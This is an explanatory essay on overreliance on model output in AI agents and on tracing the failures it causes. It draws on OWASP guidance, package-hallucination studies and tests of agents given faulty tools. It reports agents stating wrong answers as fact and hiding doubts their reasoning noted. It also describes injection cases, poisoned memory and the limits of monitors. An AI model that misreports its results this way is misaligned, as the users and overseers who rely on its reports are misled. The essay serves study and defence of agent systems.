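# Overreliance on model output in AI agents and the attribution of the failures it causes

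## Agents, overreliance and attribution

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. Model output is anything the model produces, such as an answer, a plan, code, a command to another program or a message to another agent. Some of that output is wrong, and an agent can act on it within seconds, for example by transferring money or deleting a file, whereas a wrong answer in a chat has no effect until somebody acts on it. Overreliance means acting on model output without checking it enough. Attribution means working out afterwards where a failure came from, which is harder when several agents handled the task.

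### What an agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) and declined to choose a definition. They included only products that could work with little human oversight, make at least three tool calls on their own in pursuit of a goal, change things outside themselves and cope with vague instructions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes an agent by its components, as at least one generative model plus surrounding software that gives the model tools.

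A tool is software the agent can call, such as a database, a browser, a payment service or a command line. The model writes out the name of the tool and the values to use, and the surrounding software runs the call. The result goes back to the model as more text, in the same form whether it is right or wrong, and the model then picks the next action. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes agents as typically models using tools in a loop.

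Many agents also have memory. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, separates short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. A mistake in long-term memory can affect a different task weeks later.

The main difference between a chatbot and an agent is who acts. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, note that a chatbot's user has to read each output to get any value from it, and so oversees the chatbot without extra effort. An agent may take many actions before anyone checks them. Agents can also pass outputs directly to each other, whereas one chatbot's output reaches another only if a person copies it across. The distinction is less clear once a chatbot has a search tool, as Hayum and colleagues acknowledge. But chatbots often cause harm when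 people act on what they read, Staufer and colleagues note, while agents can cause it directly.

Orchestration means deciding which agent or tool acts next, what instructions it gets and who checks the result. The orchestrator, which makes these decisions, can be ordinary code or a language model. Anthropic calls a system an "agent" only if the model directs its own steps, and a "workflow" if programmers fixed the path in advance. Most writers use the terms more loosely, but the distinction matters when something breaks, because a person chose the order of the steps in a workflow, while the model may have chosen it in an agent.

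A trace is the ordered record of a run's prompts, outputs, tool calls, results and handoffs. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) shows why an agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a trace. Suppose an agent reports three emails from Alice about the deadline. To believe this, the user has to assume that the agent queried the mailbox, that the mailbox returned three messages, and that "about the deadline" describes them fairly. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others hold. A trace written by the surrounding software is valuable as evidence because, unlike the agent's report, it is not model output.

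### An invoice in six steps

A company processes a €4,800 invoice with an agent system made up of an orchestrator, a reader agent that extracts the amount, a checker agent that approves or rejects, and a payment agent.

| Step | Who acts | What it does | What it takes as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Sends the €4,800 invoice to the reader | The invoice |
| 2 | Reader agent | Reports the amount as €48,000 | Its own reading |
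| 3 | Orchestrator | Passes €48,000 to the checker | The reader's output |
| 4 | Checker agent | Approves | The figure from step 3 |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the payment agent to pay €48,000 | The checker's approval |
| 6 | Payment agent | Pays €48,000 | The orchestrator's instruction |

The supplier receives €43,200 too much. Only step 2 introduced a false figure, and every later step passed it on. By step 6 the figure had an approval attached, so it looked better supported than when the reader first produced it, although nobody had added any evidence. This is a cascading failure, in which one component makes an error and the others accept it and pass it on. OWASP describes a similar case in which one agent misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it.

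The division of labour is realistic too. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* recommends separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". This is the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the American agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Separate roles limit what any one agent can do, but they don't guarantee that anyone looks at the original document.

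The checker in step 4 is supposed to catch errors, but whether it could have caught this one depends on what the orchestrator sent. It could have compared the extracted figure with the invoice if it had received both. With only the figure, it could confirm just that the supplier exists and that the amount is a number before approving. An approval covers only what the checker examined, and agents seem to lose track of this. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes a task whose records contained a spatial impossibility. Some models called a verification tool that checked only timestamps, then reported full confidence because the result was positive. None of the eleven models challenged the impossibility.

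### Who relies, and on what

Research on how people use machines has a settled definition of overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as adopting a system's output when that output is wrong, or delegating to a system when one shouldn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same definition and gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. Overreliance in this sense is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind, and either can occur without the other. For example, a clerk who distrusts the software may still click "approve" because forty invoices are waiting.

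For agents, overreliance is better defined slightly differently, as a person or system acting on model output without checks that match the harm an error could do. Under the older definition, relying on output is mostly a fault when the output turns out to be false. But a company that pays invoices without checking the amounts a model has read takes the same risk even when the amounts are right. The checks need only match the possible harm because checking everything is no solution, and a €40 invoice may not need a second look. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) notes that accepting unreliable work spreads errors, while exhaustive verification takes so many resources that it defeats the purpose of delegating.

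The one who relies can be a person, like the lawyers whom Ibrahim and colleagues mention, who filed a court brief containing six invented case citations from a language model. It can also be a program. A short script that copies the amount from a model's output into a payment form has no capacity for doubt, and whoever wrote it made the decision to rely, perhaps months before the first wrong figure. (OWASP already named systems alongside people when it defined overreliance in 2023.)

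An agent can also rely too much on another agent. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, an agent (a second language model) that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They altered the key part of each tool's normal result, for instance replacing the current German chancellor's name with a predecessor's. When the alterations were plausible, agents included the false content in their final answers in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for the summarising agent and 35.5% for calculations.

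High adoption of false tool results is weak evidence of overreliance on its own, because people give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know. So Yang and colleagues also looked at only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. Models still adopted the false result in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of these cases. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the tool, but several switched to a monkey, Albert II, when given altered search results. In some runs, the model's written reasoning expressed doubt about the result and even included the right value, but its answer gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

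In another of their tests, which resembles step 3 of the invoice, agents answered questions about long documents using another agent's reading report. A false claim in the report reached the final answer 94.7% of the time. Because the researchers planted every error, these rates show what happens when a tool is wrong, but not how often tools are wrong.

It is unclear whether better models solve the problem. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the reverse with a machine-learning model that classifies items in a network. Agents adopted this tool's output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. Strong models may resist a tool's output only when they have knowledge of their own to check it against. That would explain at most part of the difference, because the stronger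 agents in the 2026 study passed over better alternatives that were within their ability.

One cause of overreliance in people is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's suggestion replace one's own observation and thinking, even when contrary evidence is available. Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the mechanisms that researchers use to explain overreliance, along with complacency and the habit of offloading mental work. It is also the main concern about approval checkpoints, where an agent must wait for a person or an automated reviewer to allow an action. Studies of human reviewers have since tested this concern.

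Overreliance is easy to confuse with hallucination, which is plausible model output that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. ASD's ACSC and its partners trace hallucination to training, which typically rewards output resembling what people rate highly and does not teach a model to detect the limits of its knowledge. The €48,000 at step 2 is a hallucination in this broad sense. Overreliance begins at step 3, when something acts on that figure.

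An agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. Hayum and colleagues observe that an agent that can only read data poses a different risk from one that can change it, even if the same thing goes wrong inside both. Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. If the payment agent could send no more than €10,000 without a person's consent, the transfer would have stopped at step 6, even though the reader was wrong and the checker had missed the error. The limit would not catch a smaller error, such as misreading €480 as €4,800.

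### Three questions under one word

After the money has gone, people at the company will ask who did it, and they may mean quite different things.

In failure attribution, an engineer uses the trace to find which step caused the failure. Researchers often look for the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. The reader agent at step 2 is the obvious candidate, but the checker at step 4 is one too, since a rejection there would also have saved the money. Finding the step doesn't explain why the error happened. An investigator can follow a fault in conventional software to particular lines of code, but a model's behaviour, as Hayum and colleagues note, is spread over billions of learned numbers, with no chain of cause and effect to inspect. If the engineer runs the same invoice again, the reader may well return €4,800.

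The bank instead asks under whose identity and with whose authority the payment went out. Suppose the company, in a hurry, gave the payment agent an accounts clerk's login. The bank's records would then show that the clerk paid €48,000. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, warns against this shortcut because shared credentials leave no reliable way to tell who carried out a transaction. The authority may have come from someone else, such as a finance director who decided that approved invoices should be paid automatically. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, still listed as open questions how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone and how to tie its actions back to a human authorisation.

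Legal and organisational responsibility for the loss probably falls on the company, which chose to let agents pay its bills, though it might have a claim against the firm that sold it the reader. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. That case concerned a chatbot, so applying it to a system that moves money requires further argument. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, which is much easier to do before the money is transferred.

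The reader agent made the mistake, the clerk's name is on the payment, and the company has to resolve the problem. None of these facts implies the others. The bank's record shows whose credentials were used, and using it to assign fault would blame a clerk who may have been away at the time.

### Why security people care about honest mistakes

Nobody attacked the company, but the false €48,000 in the payment records is still a security failure. Computer security traditionally aims to keep information confidential, systems available and data intact, and a false record breaks the last of these whatever its origin. NIST's request for information accordingly lists three sources of risk specific to agents: adversarial attacks, backdoors deliberately hidden in models, and the behaviour of models that nobody has compromised.

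The scope of that last category is debatable. NIST's examples are models that exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue the wrong objectives, which sounds more serious than misplacing a zero. Researchers at Princeton University argue that inconsistency is enough to make an agent a threat, even if it isn't misaligned. An airline agent that grants a refund in three of five identical attempts is, in effect, enforcing the airline's rules at random. They draw on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from late 2025, in which reliability had improved far less than accuracy. They take their wider view from aviation and nuclear engineering, which have long treated failures as a major concern even when no attacker is involved. One could object that a category this wide turns every software bug into a security incident, though that objection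 is much weaker for an agent that can spend money than for one that formats a report badly.

It is also practical to treat mistakes and attacks together, because both can pass through steps that accept earlier outputs without checking them. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, other agents come to trust a procurement agent's outputs implicitly, and an intruder who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can then approve payments without setting off an alarm. Hayum and colleagues imagine a malicious web page that gets a purchasing agent to accept grossly inflated prices. Anyone able to make the reader return €48,000 would collect that amount, because steps 3 to 6 don't check the figure, and an investigator with only the payment record could not tell a misread invoice from a doctored one.

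## How security guidance first described overreliance, 2023–2024

Early security guidance on overreliance came from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community led by a US nonprofit foundation. It publishes free security advice, including "Top 10" lists of the most common problems in a field. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reports that Steve Wilson, a software executive, wrote version 0.1 of a list for language models over one weekend in spring 2023 because he knew of no comprehensive guide to their weaknesses. The foundation approved the project in May. In the O'Reilly book chapter *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls asking ChatGPT for a draft and sending the result to one of OWASP's founders for an opinion. By version 1.1, which OWASP (2023) published on 16 October, the team included nearly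 500 experts.

### The ninth entry

Overreliance was ninth on OWASP's list. The first version of *LLM09* defined it as "systems or people" depending on a language model for decisions or content without sufficient oversight. In version 1.1, *LLM09* defined it as a model presenting false information in an authoritative manner and people or systems trusting it "without oversight or confirmation". The new definition added a security breach to the possible consequences, which had been misinformation, miscommunication, legal issues and damage to reputation. But it also narrowed the idea, because acting on unchecked output now counted as overreliance only if the output was wrong.

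OWASP gave four "attack scenarios", though two of them have no attacker:

- Somebody feeds misleading material to a model that a news organisation uses to write articles, and the organisation spreads disinformation.
- A model plagiarises, and the organisation using it gets into copyright trouble.
- A development team accepts a model's code suggestions, along with their insecure default settings.
- A model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, and a developer who trusts the model installs a malicious one.

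In each case, somebody on the staff could have looked at the output before it did any harm. The eight preventive measures are more varied. Applied to the €4,800 invoice that the reader agent misread as €48,000, they would look roughly like this:

| | OWASP's measure | Applied to the invoice | Who could notice the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review outputs and compare several responses to one prompt | Have the reader extract the amount three times | A script, if the readings differ |
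| 2 | Cross-check with trusted external sources | Look up the purchase order | A person or a script |
| 3 | Improve the model, for example by further training | Train the reader on invoices | Nobody, but errors may become rarer |
| 4 | Validate output automatically against known facts | Block amounts that differ from the purchase order | A script |
| 5 | Split the task among agents | Use a reader, a checker and a payment agent | The checker, if it receives the invoice |
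| 6 | Tell users about the risks | Warn accounts staff about misread amounts | A person |
| 7 | Design interfaces that encourage responsible use | Label the amount as model output | A person |
| 8 | Establish secure coding practices | Review the code that connects the agents | A person, before the system runs |

Warnings and labels would not have prevented this payment, because no clerk saw the figure before the money went out. An automatic comparison with the purchase order would have stopped it, if the company had one. Reading the invoice several times is less dependable, because it catches random slips, but if a smudge hides the decimal point, all three readings may return €48,000.

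### Splitting the work among agents

In the fifth measure, which was in the entry from the first version, OWASP told developers to divide complex tasks among different agents. This arrangement now causes much of the difficulty. OWASP expected it to reduce hallucinations because "each agent can be held accountable for a smaller task", and so assumed that dividing tasks makes errors rarer and blame clearer.

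The reasoning about errors is odd, because people may take more care when they have to answer for a mistake, but a language model extracting an amount has no comparable stake. Smaller tasks might still be easier for a model, so the advice could be right for a different reason. Suppose a single agent handles 95% of invoices correctly. If four agents share the work, every part has to be right and no agent corrects another, each must succeed about 98.7% of the time to match it, since 0.987 to the fourth power is about 0.95. Dividing the work helps if the smaller tasks are easy enough to raise each agent's success rate above 98.7%, or if one agent catches another's mistakes. OWASP gave no figures for either effect, and researchers tested the idea in experiments in 2025 and 2026.

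The measure seems to work for assigning blame to the reader agent, which had a single task and did it incorrectly. The checker is harder to judge, because if nobody told it to compare the amount with the invoice, the fault lies with whoever divided the work. Separate agents do leave handoffs in the trace, where an engineer can see the amount change from €4,800 to €48,000. OWASP was probably right that this makes an error easier to locate, but holding someone accountable requires more than locating the error.

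### One wrong figure, three endings

Two other entries on OWASP's 2023 list dealt with bad model output. Insecure Output Handling (*LLM02*) means passing model output to other software without enough validation. In one scenario, an application lets users query a database by chatting with a model, and runs a query from the model that deletes every table. Excessive Agency (*LLM08*) lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected output, whether the cause is an attack, a hallucination or a poor model. OWASP traced it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

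Suppose invoice-reading software wrongly returns €48,000 and the money leaves the account. If a clerk assumed the figure was correct and pressed "pay", the failure is Overreliance, and the clerk should have opened the invoice. If a script copied the figure into a payment order without checking it against the supplier's agreed limit, the failure is Insecure Output Handling, and the script needed a validation rule. If the payment agent could send any sum to anyone without approval, the failure is Excessive Agency, and the agent needed a spending limit.

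These categories are less distinct when there is no clerk, because the script is also a "system" that trusts false information without confirmation, which makes it overreliant under OWASP's definition. In *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), OWASP promised clearer differences between related risks, but it drew only a loose distinction. Output handling concerned outputs before they go downstream, and overreliance concerned broader dependence on their accuracy and appropriateness. It may be more useful to check separately whether the next program can safely accept a value and whether the value is true. A format check would accept €48,000 because it is a valid amount of money, whether or not it is the correct amount.

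Much of the 2023 advice that suits agents was in OWASP's Excessive Agency entry. OWASP told developers to apply least privilege to tools, to have the receiving system decide whether an action is allowed, and to require a person's approval for all actions. In its example, a malicious message tricks an assistant that summarises email into sending spam, which is possible because the assistant's plugin can send mail as well as read it. A read-only plugin or a read-only login would prevent this even if nobody is paying attention. Requiring the user to press "send" would also prevent it, but depends on the user noticing the spam.

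### Package names that models invent

The best documented of OWASP's four scenarios is a model suggesting a software package that doesn't exist. Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and anyone can upload to these registries. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails harmlessly. But if an attacker has already registered that name, the same command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

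Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, asked several models 2,500 programming questions and published a harmless package under one of the package names they repeatedly made up. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated mirrors and security scanners also download packages, so the number of people affected is unclear.

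Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, carried out the first large study of package names invented by models. They gave 16 models prompts based on popular questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from any install commands, and also asked each model which packages the code and the original task required. Of the resulting 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from registry lists of January 2024. That share averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

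An attacker needs invented package names that models repeat. When Spracklen and colleagues ran 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten runs, while 39% never reappeared. Comparing several responses, as OWASP's first measure suggests, would therefore miss many of these errors. Looking the name up in the registry isn't reliable either, because an attacker may already have registered it. However, when asked directly, three of the four models the researchers tested could tell real names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy.

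Newer models still invent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. That is close to the rate for commercial models in 2024, and the one open model's rate was about the same as the others'. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models for lists. The old prompts may also have been in the new models' training data, which would make the rates look too low.

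All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports more reassuring results from five newer models, whose code contained 47 invented names among 403 different Python modules, mostly isolated mistakes. But its sample was much smaller than the nearly 200,000 responses Churilov analysed, so it could easily have missed errors that models share but rarely make.

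Attackers seem to have used few of these names so far. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed for containing malware.

Results are much worse for some smaller models. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, including small open ones, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents before it answers, cut this to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names as the model writes them. This can restrict the model to names on an approved list, but it protects users only if the list excludes packages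 that attackers have registered.

Spracklen and colleagues assumed a user who installs what the model recommends without checking it enough. A coding agent can run the install command itself, so even a careful user has no chance to hesitate. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested what agents do when an attacker has changed a project's setup instructions. The agents were far better at catching suspicious package names than suspicious sources, and installed from untrusted registries almost unconditionally. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding assistants invent the addresses of code repositories as well as package names, and fetch whatever is at those addresses.

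A package name invented by a model spread into other agents' instructions without any attacker. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, describes a nonexistent npm package called react-codeshift, apparently a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. He traced the name to 47 model-written "skills", files of instructions for agents, that a developer had added to a public repository in October 2025. People copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories. Eriksen then registered it with a harmless package. After the usual first-day traffic from scanners, the package continued to get between one and four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions. He couldn't see who was downloading it, but his inference is plausible. None of the people who copied the files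 seem to have checked that the package existed.

An agent can also make a poor choice among real packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared package changes that agents and people proposed in software projects. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of cases, against 1.6% for people, and a patched version was usually available. The changes were submitted as pull requests, so a project's maintainers could read them and reject them.

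### From overreliance to misinformation

OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition of its list in November 2024 and highlighted an expanded Excessive Agency entry, which it considered more important now that models were acting with less direct human oversight. It did not mention that Overreliance no longer had its own entry. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* now covered overreliance as "a related issue" that arises when users trust model output too much and fail to verify it.

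The new entry was better in several ways. It included real cases, such as the Air Canada chatbot and the invented court decisions, and named biased training data and incomplete information as causes of error besides hallucination. It described how attackers look for package names that coding assistants often invent. In another scenario, which OWASP said requires no attacker, a company offers an inaccurate medical chatbot, patients are harmed and the company loses in court. OWASP also recommended using retrieval and training human reviewers not to over-rely on the output they check.

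OWASP had removed "systems" from its definition of overreliance, so the definition no longer covered a script that pays whatever amount a model returns. OWASP also dropped its advice to split tasks among agents and to compare several responses. Dropping the task-splitting advice may have been sensible, since OWASP had offered little support for it, but the entry gave no advice in its place on how agents should check one another. Academic usage also centred on people. Examples from Ibrahim and colleagues in 2025 include a user who accepts biased advice and a hospital that introduces AI diagnosis without adequate verification.

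The revision was also incomplete, because OWASP's renamed entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, still explained how it differed from "Overreliance", which was no longer on the list. The clearest description of machines relying on model output was now in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which noted that agent systems typically use the output of earlier model calls to direct later ones. As agents spread, that entry rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

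Most of the measures in the Misinformation entry, including user training, risk warnings, clear labels and human fact-checking, still depend on somebody reading the output before it takes effect. Retrieval and further training may reduce errors, but they don't stop the ones that remain. Only automatic validation could have blocked the €48,000 payment without anyone reading the output, and OWASP recommended it in a single sentence, for "key outputs", especially in high-stakes environments.

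The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre deals with this more directly in its guidance, advising organisations to avoid systems in which a model's responses automatically trigger payments, emails, scripts or configuration changes without checks. The company in the invoice example could say it had complied, since its checker agent approved the amount before the payment.

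## Threat models of early 2025 and how a wrong output becomes an action

OWASP published its guide to the threats facing AI agents in early 2025 and revised it that December. The guide is a threat model, a document that describes how a system could fail or come under attack and what its builders can do about it. The revised version lists 17 threats. Those most closely related to overreliance and attribution are cascading hallucination (T5), repudiation and untraceability (T8), and overwhelming the human in the loop (T10).

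OWASP already had a list of risks for language-model applications, but it thought agents added new threats and made some old ones worse. An agent has memory and tools, so a false statement can outlast the conversation it came from and trigger actions. Agents also follow several lines of reasoning and action at once, which makes their work hard to reconstruct from logs. Human review, the usual safeguard, becomes harder to provide as the number of agents grows.

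OWASP introduced the term "cascading hallucinations" for inaccurate information that an agent generates and its memory, tools or other agents then reinforce. This can happen inside a single agent. Developers often have an agent review its own work to catch mistakes, but OWASP warned that self-critique can also reinforce a false statement. The guide describes this threat, T5, as an attack, and all four of its scenarios involve an attacker. In one, the attacker plants a false treatment guideline in a medical agent's answers. But the definition doesn't require an attacker, and the misread invoice fits it. OWASP's remedies include validating outputs against several sources and rechecking model-generated knowledge before using it in critical decisions.

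T8 covers actions that nobody can trace or account for, because the logs are incomplete or the decision-making is opaque. In one scenario, an attacker tampers with a financial system's records so that they omit unauthorised transactions. In another, logging fails, and a regulated company can't show whether its agent followed the rules. OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter afterwards. In the invoice example, such a log would prove that the reader returned €48,000. To show whether the checker had seen the invoice, it would also have to record what the orchestrator sent the checker.

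T10 is about reviewers who get more requests than they can consider properly and so rush their approvals. An attacker can cause this with artificial deadlines and needlessly complex cases, but a large enough number of agents would probably have the same effect. OWASP suggests automating low-risk decisions and reserving human review for high-risk anomalies, which works only if the system judges the risk correctly. Suppose a person reviews every payment above €10,000. If the system misreads a €48,000 invoice as €4,800, nobody reviews it, because the system compares the misread amount with the threshold.

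The remedies for T5 and T10 also conflict, since a second validation is more work for somebody. OWASP acknowledged that this validation would have the same scaling problems as human oversight. Even a reviewer who isn't overwhelmed may have too little information. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, gives the example of an assistant that tells a finance employee a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". A poisoned memory entry has influenced the verification, and the employee, who reviews only the assistant's summary of it, approves a fraudulent payment.

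### From a misread figure to a payment

A model's context is the text it receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Most of the mechanism consists of false text moving from one context to another:

1. A model outputs something false. The reader agent reports the amount on a €4,800 invoice as €48,000.
2. The statement enters a context as fact. The orchestrator now has a line giving the amount as €48,000, and nothing in that line shows that it is one model's reading of a document.
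3. The statement fills in a tool call. The payment agent writes an instruction to the bank's software, with the supplier's account number and 48,000 as the amount.
4. The tool succeeds technically. The bank's software confirms that the account exists and that the company has enough money, then reports a completed payment. The report is true, but it concerns the transfer and not the invoice. Next to the wrong amount, it looks like confirmation.
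5. The agent writes the result to memory. The supplier's record now includes a paid invoice for €48,000, so if the reader makes the same mistake next month, the figure will match the supplier's history.
6. Another agent receives the conclusion without its grounds. A budgeting agent asks what this supplier charges and gets €48,000, without the invoice or any sign that a model once misread it.

The order can vary. In the invoice example, the checker received a conclusion without the reasons for it before any money moved. No component has to malfunction after the first error. The bank's software, the memory and the orchestrator all work as intended.

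*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim. By this test, the payment agent adopts the false €48,000 figure even though it never says the amount is correct. Searching the trace for agents that repeat the figure could therefore miss some that relied on it.

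### Ten steps with a two per cent error rate

Suppose a task takes ten steps and an agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 81.7%, which leaves an 18.3% chance of at least one error. Checking each step helps, but how much depends on which errors the checker can see:

| Check after each step | Errors left per step | Chance of at least one error in ten steps |
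|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18.3% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Blind to half of errors, catches 80% of the rest | 1.2% | 11.4% |
| Two such checks with the same blind spot | 1.04% | 9.9% |

A checker that receives the extracted amount but not the invoice cannot tell whether the amount was misread, however capable its model is. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot lowers the risk only from 11.4% to 9.9%. If the checkers had no blind spots and failed independently, a second one would lower it from 3.9% to 0.8%. Shared blind spots are a realistic concern because different models often make the same mistakes. For example, five models all invented the same 104 package names.

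These figures assume that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, that a check corrects every error it catches and never spoils a correct output, and that agents don't notice their own mistakes later. All of these assumptions are doubtful. The figures also give every error equal weight, although a typing mistake in a file note costs nothing and one wrong amount can cost €43,200.

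The position of the checks also matters. A single check at the end that caught 80% of the runs containing an error would leave a risk of 3.7%, slightly lower than the risk left by checking all ten steps, and would take much less work. But this is useful only if no earlier step has done anything irreversible. For the invoice, the obvious place to check is just before the payment.

### Whether agents question tool results

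Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tools to see what agents would do. They built a test system with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, and gave four agents 30 tasks that each had a second route to the right answer. In most runs the researchers set up one of nine faults. For example, a database might be locked, the agent might lack permission to read a file, or a tool might return only some of the data. The 2,100 runs with faults ended as follows:

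| Model | Correct answer | No result, or an honest report of failure | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

The type of fault explained more of the wrong answers than the choice of model did. When a file was off limits, agents mostly admitted failure, but they stated a wrong answer as fact in 15.3% of runs. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked complete, they did so in 38.3%. In one case, an agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". To confirm that the content of the result was responsible, they kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the tool returned.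 Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it plainly refused.

They describe these wrong answers as fabrications, which seems harsh when the sum is correct for the rows the agent received. The error is better seen as overreliance, because the agent assumed that a successful call had returned every row.

Several measures helped, but they helped least when the data looked complete. Telling agents to report missing data and never make up values lowered wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not help with incomplete data. Written reasoning was more useful, since wrong answers rose to 25.6% when the researchers removed it.

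Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, which combined a stronger model with code that compared the numbers in an answer with the tool outputs. It raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut wrong ones to 10.8%. When the data was incomplete, wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor engaged only after a visible error, and the numbers in these answers matched what the tool had returned. An earlier version of the monitor only asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

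Plausibility made a similar difference when Yang and colleagues altered the results of searches and calculations. The 68.0% adoption rate for search was for plausible alterations. The rate fell to 12.6% for unrelated answers, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. With calculations, the models adopted 56.3% of moderately wrong results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. The overall rate was 24.5% for much larger errors, including errors by a factor of ten like the one in the invoice.

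Six models also adopted false calculation results more often when the results came from a tool they had called (40.2% of cases) than when the user supplied the same results (1.8%). The two set-ups also differed in which tools were available, so this doesn't prove that models defer to tools. Still, testing how a model handles doubtful text in a prompt may reveal little about how it will behave as an agent.

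Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models adopted plausible false results in 49–59% of cases, and in 33–40% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. Both ranges are below the averages for the 14 models in the main test, but still high. All four models have successors, which may do better.

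Agents often don't act on their doubts. When two Qwen models with visible reasoning gave a false calculation result, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of cases and the correct value in 64–73%. Yet agents warned the user in only 4.2% of all answers containing false search or calculation results, or 1.5% excluding the one model that warned often. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the answer could therefore catch errors that users can't see. Instructing agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls helped a little, reducing adoption of false results from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for calculations.

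*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading tool feedback could end up worse off than the same agents given no feedback.

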